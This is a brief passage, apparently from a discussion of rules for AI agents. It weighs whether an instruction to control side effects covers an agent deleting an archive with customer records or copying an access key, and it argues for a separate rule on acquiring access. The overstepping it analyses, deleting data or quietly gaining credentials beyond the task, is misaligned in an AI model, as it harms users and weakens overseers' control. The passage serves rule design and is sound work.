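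This wording suits the deleted archive, since a user who asks for more disk space has not asked to lose customer records. It is harder to apply to a copied key. If new access counts as a real-world side effect, the agent should avoid copying the key unless the task requires it. If only visible changes count, the agent can copy the key without breaking the rule until it uses the key to open something. A separate rule about acquiring access is therefore still useful alongside an instruction to control side effects.
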